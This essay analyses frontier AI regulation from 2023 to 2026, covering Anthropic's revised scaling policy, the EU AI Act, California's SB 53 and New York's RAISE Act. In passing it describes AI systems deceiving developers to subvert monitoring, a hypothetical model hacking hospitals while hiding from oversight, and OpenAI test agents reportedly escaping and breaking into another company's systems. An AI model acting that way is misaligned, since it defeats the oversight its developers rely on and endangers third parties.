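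The policy still seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says that blocking dangerous biological questions required work from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, and staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without this policy or one very like it. He is an employee and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account is more credible because he also calls the policy's effect on security mixed and doubts whether the work on classifiers was worth all the effort.

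### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this promise, which stood until February 2026, to mean that the company would pause unilaterally if it had to.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, it will keep the ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting model weights against state-backed hackers is now a recommendation.

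Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals and concern what it calls "highly capable" models. Its test case for now is AI research, where such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong protections, it will delay until its own are as good. But it promises no delay if a careless rival has a comparable model, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most and would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

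Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports will also cover some models used only inside the company, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously. Outsiders usually know least about models during this internal use. A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments.

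Most of this remains self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge the risk. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether those conditions apply. An amendment in April 2026 let the trust request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions to version 3.0 by 8 July.

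### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that some safeguards may be beyond any single company, citing the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

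Karnofsky added that the old policy had created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required defences ready by then without a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Staff knew what would follow if they declared a threshold crossed, and this put pressure on their assessment of the risk.

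Signs of this difficulty appeared shortly before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have prompted it, but the old policy was close to becoming burdensome for Anthropic.

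Critics objected most to the broken promise. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had used the policy to bind itself in advance. Another wrote that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also complained about the broken promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

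Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the pledge was firm. According to Williams and Freund, the exception to the pledge in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was never unconditional, but the first exception was so narrow that early readers had good reason to take the pledge seriously.

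Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They reason that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think dropping the pledge openly was better. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

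Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it also supports much of the critics' argument. Anthropic kept its policy while the safeguards were manageable and changed it before they could do the company serious harm. The board could approve the change after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company had a say. The Seoul promise to stop was not a clear safeguard against the change either, because Anthropic had publicly explained its new approach, as the text required.

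### Whether promises lead to law

Supporters of voluntary commitments have presented them as preparation for law. The White House called its own "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When the companies signed at Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, told the UK government that the promises helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Karnofsky hoped that company policies would serve as a testing ground, and that legislators would treat them as a minimum if political will was strong.

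Disclosure rules have largely built on companies' voluntary policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice contain similar duties. Anthropic claims that voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform all three. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. It is easier to require a document when the leading companies have already written one, and harder for them to call the requirement impossible.

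Legislators who model laws on a company's safety policy may also copy its weaknesses, much as the judges in Lauren Edelman's study did with employers' procedures. Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the policy from which it removed the pause pledge was not the document it had prepared for regulators.

Critics argue that voluntary commitments delay law by diverting effort as much as by giving false reassurance. One critic on LessWrong guessed that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's people and money had gone into testing models and negotiating company commitments instead of campaigning for limits on the computation used in training. Another participant thought that estimate was too high. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits. If he is right, the work on company commitments did very little to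 delay them.

The companies' voluntary commitments did not stop Biden from imposing a reporting duty three months after the first seven companies signed. His successor removed that duty, and Congress passed no lasting replacement. It is impossible to know whether Congress would have felt more pressure to pass one if the companies had promised nothing.

The case that voluntary policies prepared the way for regulation is much weaker for laws that would limit what a company may train or release. An early advocate of company policies warned in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they were no substitute for regulation, partly because not every developer would adopt them. Anthropic now holds that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, possibly under national law. But in February 2026 it reported that safety had made no meaningful progress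 at the federal level. The same announcement explained why the company could no longer promise to hold back on its own.

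## 2023–2026: how the binding laws were drafted and amended

The European Union, California and New York passed laws on frontier models in these years, but Congress did not. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. California's first bill and New York's original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The laws the two states enacted mostly require companies to publish and report information.

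Critics call this industry capture, meaning that the regulated companies shaped the law to suit themselves. The usual defence is that the early drafts were unworkable or could never have passed. Readers can check some of these claims by comparing successive drafts of each law clause by clause.

### Europe adds rules for models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the industry paid attention to general-purpose models. The draft regulated AI by use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had duties, but the developer of the underlying model would have had almost none. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for model developers.

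France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, in the last weeks of negotiation. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the danger came from how people used a model rather than from the model itself. France and Germany also had young AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, argued publicly against strict rules on models.

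The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. GPT-4 had probably passed that threshold, but Mistral's models of the time had not. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The three governments therefore failed to keep the duties voluntary, but the heavier ones applied first to American companies.

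The Act kept their preferred instrument in another form, since a provider can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, appointed independent experts to draft the code, and about a thousand participants could comment. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The early drafts required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In March 2025 the third draft moved this risk to a list that companies might consider, and civil-society groups protested.

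Developers did less well on outside testing. The final code of July 2025 still requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. A company can do without them only if its model resembles one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

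That same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the model rules, due to apply in August 2025, and the rules for high-risk uses, due a year later. The Commission let the model rules take effect on time. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

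The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring have moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as toys, have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The model duties kept their date, and the Commission can still enforce them from August 2026, so saying that Europe delayed the AI Act is misleading for frontier developers. The Commission blamed the delay on late technical standards, which companies needed to prove compliance. This explanation is consistent with keeping the date for the model duties, since model providers already had the code of practice.

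### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that companies would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled.

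SB 1047 changed a good deal that year. Wiener had planned a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but lawmakers gave its work to a board within an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Other changes made the bill stricter, such as starting outside audits in 2026 rather than in 2028, the date proposed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. CIO Dive quoted a statement that supporters had worked with open-source advocates and Anthropic to improve the bill.

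SB 1047's liability rules were milder than many opponents suggested. As Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could have obtained a fine from a careless developer only if the breach led to serious harm. Otherwise, the state could only have asked a court for an injunction ordering the developer to stop or correct the breach, though the court could have issued one before anyone was hurt.

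Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models and ignored the settings in which people used them, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He then asked experts for a policy framework, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. His objection applies to it at least as much as to SB 1047. The bills differed mainly in how much they demanded of companies, so Newsom probably had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message.

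| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn off models it controls | No requirement |
| Developer's main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
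| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computation used for training, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 had been stricter a few months earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways in which lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes to lawmakers.

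Two other amendments affected what officials and the public can find out. Lawmakers narrowed several kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must report, to those that cause actual harm. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. Nor must it report losing control of a model, unless death, injury or catastrophic damage follows or the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Much of the value of incident reporting is early warning, most of which this change removed.

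Under the other amendment, developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, but they must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This change is easier to defend, because officials still learn something about internal use, which outsiders rarely see, and publishing the details could help an attacker.

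Lawmakers passed the bill without several changes that opponents had requested in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked for 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty and for more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents. They also objected to the reports on internal use and to special whistleblower rules for one industry.

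They also disputed the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model, as China's DeepSeek had shown. Newsom's expert group had given the same reason for its warning against judging developers by size. Lawmakers nevertheless raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which relieved smaller developers of most duties but left the largest developers' duties unchanged.

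Anthropic supported SB 53, telling lawmakers in a letter that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. If so, the law would mainly be useful for stopping companies from retreating from these practices later under competitive pressure. SB 53 offers only weak protection against this, because a company must follow its framework but can rewrite it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

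### New York: the RAISE Act loses its ban

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the version Gounardes introduced in March 2025 banned dangerous releases and required yearly outside audits. Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul then had it rewritten.

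| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, including contractors | None | None |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Those showing an increased risk, such as escape of the weights | The same, and any actual critical harm | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage |
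| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of the cost of training computation | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | No provision |
| Regulator with power to make rules | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The March 2025 version would have set higher maximum fines for larger developers. A company that had spent $2 billion on computation for its frontier models could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. The New York State Senate's June version reduced that maximum to $10 million.

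The bill that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 no longer contained provisions on audits or whistleblower protection, so Governor Hochul can't be responsible for removing them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly lists both among the 2026 amendments' deletions.

When Hochul signed New York's AI safety and transparency bill on 19 December 2025, she complained in her memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it the following year. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed a complete rewrite and treated it as her best offer, though legislative leaders strengthened it. Andrews, in *Hochul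 enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

The ban on dangerous releases would also have covered some use inside the company, because RAISE originally defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for developing and testing models or complying with the law. A developer might have broken the ban by using a dangerous model internally before any customer had seen it. Under the amended definition, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to others. The original also gave the attorney general and the state's homeland-security division access on request to the full safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended law requires companies to keep the redacted material for five years but doesn't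 expressly give officials the same access.

The rewrite did strengthen New York's law in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds reports on each new model and regular summaries of internal risks, much like California's. Large developers must also register with the new office, name their main owners and pay its running costs. The penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, but the office can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, and California's agencies have no comparable power. New York also keeps its 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, although both states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

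Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Washington tries to block the states

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

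President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

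Political pressure worked better in Utah. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had many of SB 53's features and had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration helped stop it. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, so supporting the bill evidently did not ruin his standing with his party's voters.

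The main lawsuits, brought by xAI and the Justice Department, were over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated decision systems rather than frontier models. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies largely on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many testing and safety requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have retreated partly because of the lawsuits, but they set no precedent against California or New York.

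In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt them. By the end of November neither the commission's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling on preemption.

Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and its members were moving away from a broad ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE.

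In the November elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress. That month Trahan proposed changing the clause so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. At the start of December 2026 no federal statute had overridden either state's frontier law.

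The industry's case for preemption is that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting definitions would burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that figure covers AI laws of every kind, and the frontier laws of California and New York exempt small businesses from most duties. Hochul's amendments removed the strongest provisions of New York's law, but they also made it much more like California's, which left companies with less reason to complain about conflicting state rules.

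At the same debate, Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted the case for a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum like the one Trahan proposes would leave states free to respond to new risks, but companies might still face several different sets of rules above that minimum.

### Capture or compromise

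Federal lobbying filings are limited evidence of capture because they don't show what a company spent on a single bill, let alone a clause, and they leave out lobbying in state capitals. They put OpenAI's spending at $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta's at about $24 million in 2024. When Hochul signed RAISE, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) described a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", but this is a claim from the sponsor's press release, not a figure from a filing.

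Campaign money is clearer evidence of what some people in the industry wanted. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. But in February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. It is too simple to say that "the industry" bought the laws, because developers and their backers were paying for opposite results.

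The amendments themselves are better evidence. Some made the laws easier to follow. New York adopted California's definitions, for example, so a developer can write one framework for both states. Hochul's complaint about vagueness also had some merit, because RAISE did not specify how much risk was "unreasonable", and a developer might have learned the answer only in court. Still, judges routinely apply standards of reasonable care in negligence cases, and lawmakers could have told the new office to define unreasonable risk instead of deleting the ban.

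The lower penalties are much harder to defend as a matter of workability, since a duty is no easier to follow when the fine for breaking it is $1 million instead of $10 million. But the cut may matter less than it seems, because a developer that stood to gain $50 million by skipping a test would not be deterred by either sum, even if it were certain to pay. The loss of injunctions in New York is more serious, because an order to withdraw a model could cost a company far more than the fine, and a court could issue it before a disaster.

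The argument that the laws would otherwise not have passed is stronger. Newsom vetoed a bill that banned dangerous releases, and Hochul made her signature depend on amendments that removed such a ban. Supporters in both states had to choose between a weaker law and quite possibly no law. But this doesn't explain why the governors objected. Because a governor can veto a bill, a company may be able to weaken it by persuading the governor alone.

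The companies would also have done better if they had fully captured the lawmaking process. They failed to get a pause on Europe's model rules, a 60-day grace period in California or a ten-year moratorium in Congress. In New York, the rewrite that removed the ban on dangerous releases also created a developer-funded regulator that can write new rules for developers without another bill.

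## 2026: the first year of California's disclosure law

SB 53, the first American statute written specifically for frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's law. It requires each large company to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. This arrangement suits a legislature without technical experts of its own.

### Duties and thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained such a model would therefore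 avoid the heavier duties on large developers until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report at release | All frontier developers | Intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
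| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Truthful statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; for large developers, none about following the framework either |
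| Whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Do not silence or punish them; large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards for such models, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger of a model getting around oversight inside the company. The legislature did not set these thresholds itself or require any particular safeguard.

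A developer can include the report required at release in its system card, the document that companies already publish about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The duty begins when people outside the company can use the model, so a model used only by the company's own staff needs no public report. Confidential summaries of the risks from internal use are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company sets.

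Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly entitle officials to read it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law without risking this fine. SB 53 also does not expressly authorize anyone to ask a court to stop a release or make a company carry out a missing test.

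The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand more documents. The attorney general can issue subpoenas. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The public learns much less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its anonymised annual reports until January 2027, so it has no duty to publish even a count of incidents during the first year.

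Employees may turn out to be the better source. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who suffers retaliation, such as dismissal, can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

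These employees are in much the same position as the mine safety directors in Braithwaite's fieldwork who spoke privately to inspectors, and the statute gives them some reason to talk. An engineer who finds a problem but doesn't hold such a job can rely only on California's general whistleblower law.

### What a developer must report as an incident

After the 2025 amendments, the law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that has already happened: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

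That third part depends on a separate definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

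Suppose a model breaks into a hospital group's computers on its own and does $300 million of damage without injuring anyone. On the most natural reading of the act, the developer does not have to report this as harm from a catastrophic risk, because the damage is too small. A collapse in the hospital group's share price would not change this, because the act excludes lost equity value.

The remaining part covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It requires no injury or damage, so the state can get a warning before anyone is hurt. But deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, and the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

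If the model in the hospital example had hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring software, the developer might have to report the incident after all. The developer's engineers would first have to decide whether the model had deceived the monitor or merely worked around it, and whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The 15 days start when someone discovers the incident, usually one of the company's own employees.

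SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that leads only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but the company still has no duty to report such a theft.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for a stronger one in August, after its models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

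### Rules that companies write for themselves

In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, describes how the law works: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." He said the only requirement is to follow through.

In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that publishing frameworks was already standard practice among the major developers, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Before 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its framework risked its reputation and perhaps a federal lawsuit for deception. Now California's attorney general can enforce such a promise by showing only that the company broke it, without proving that anyone relied on it or suffered from the breach. A large developer also can no longer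 abandon its framework altogether.

A developer can still weaken its framework, because nobody has to approve a change. It has 30 days to publish and justify the new version, so it could apparently relax a rule on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and explain the change at the end of the month. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge would probably have been lawful even if the pledge had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the company published its reasons with the new policy.

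The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one developer promises that before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model could help with biological weapons. Another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the test, the first has broken its framework and the second almost certainly has not, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

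Companies have some reasons not to write vague frameworks. A framework must cover all ten subjects, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant document", so he could argue that an empty policy breaks the law. Customers, investors and European regulators may also want more detail. A fine of $1 million gives a very large company little reason either to follow its own rules or to dilute them. The embarrassment of a lawsuit, and the internal documents it might bring out, are probably a stronger motive for both.

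A company can also separate its ambitions from its legal duties by keeping two documents. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The voluntary document is still partly covered by the law, because SB 53 forbids a company from making misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. A court might also treat the two documents together as the company's framework, since the statutory definition covers any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks.

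### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards by level of dangerous capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

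OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI's reading was that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's capacity to work independently over a long period. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

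OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification while the model was in dispute. If a developer can decide what its own rule means when it releases a model, the duty to follow that rule does little to constrain it. A court would not have to accept the company's reading. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework.

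The same difficulty arises when a company decides how dangerous a model is. After OpenAI's test agents escaped in July, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that the internal model "looks awfully like" one at Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project's founder agreed. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI announced its first Critical model on 3 September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). SB 53 leaves that classification to the developer unless the attorney general is prepared to dispute it in court.

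In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. It based the allegations mainly on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. In the framework, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would assign a "risk tier" from one to three, which determined the necessary safeguards.

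Forlini checked this against the system cards for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the cards mentioned a tier or had a section corresponding to any of the four categories. They did report assessments under the Preparedness Framework.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, in OpenAI's account | Explains how its practices fit particular regulations | The foundation of its approach to severe risks |
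| Ratings | Tiers one to three in each category | Levels such as High and Critical |
| Loss of control | One of the four categories | Not assessed, according to the Midas Project |
| Published rating for Astra | None | Critical in cybersecurity |

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks. Based on how it describes the two documents, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness assessments are the ones the newer framework requires, under different names. That argument is fairly plausible for cybersecurity, but much less so for loss of control if, as the Midas Project claims, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger.

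OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarise in their release reports the catastrophic-risk assessments made under their frameworks, and the results, and the act expressly covers a model's escape from control. OpenAI therefore seems either to have made the loss-of-control assessment and left the result out of the report, or to have broken its own framework by not making it. The argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, which the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention.

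The Midas Project, however, is a campaigning organisation working from public documents. It cannot see what OpenAI tested internally or told the state in confidence, and no court has ruled on its claims. The possible penalty is also uncertain, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A court could treat three releases without tiers as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or count each missing tier separately, for twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

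If the group is right, the law made OpenAI add a danger to its written policy that its older framework did not cover, but did not make it publish a rating for that danger when it released a new model. That would fit the definition of a symbolic rule almost exactly. The commitment would still be useful to a prosecutor, who could accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

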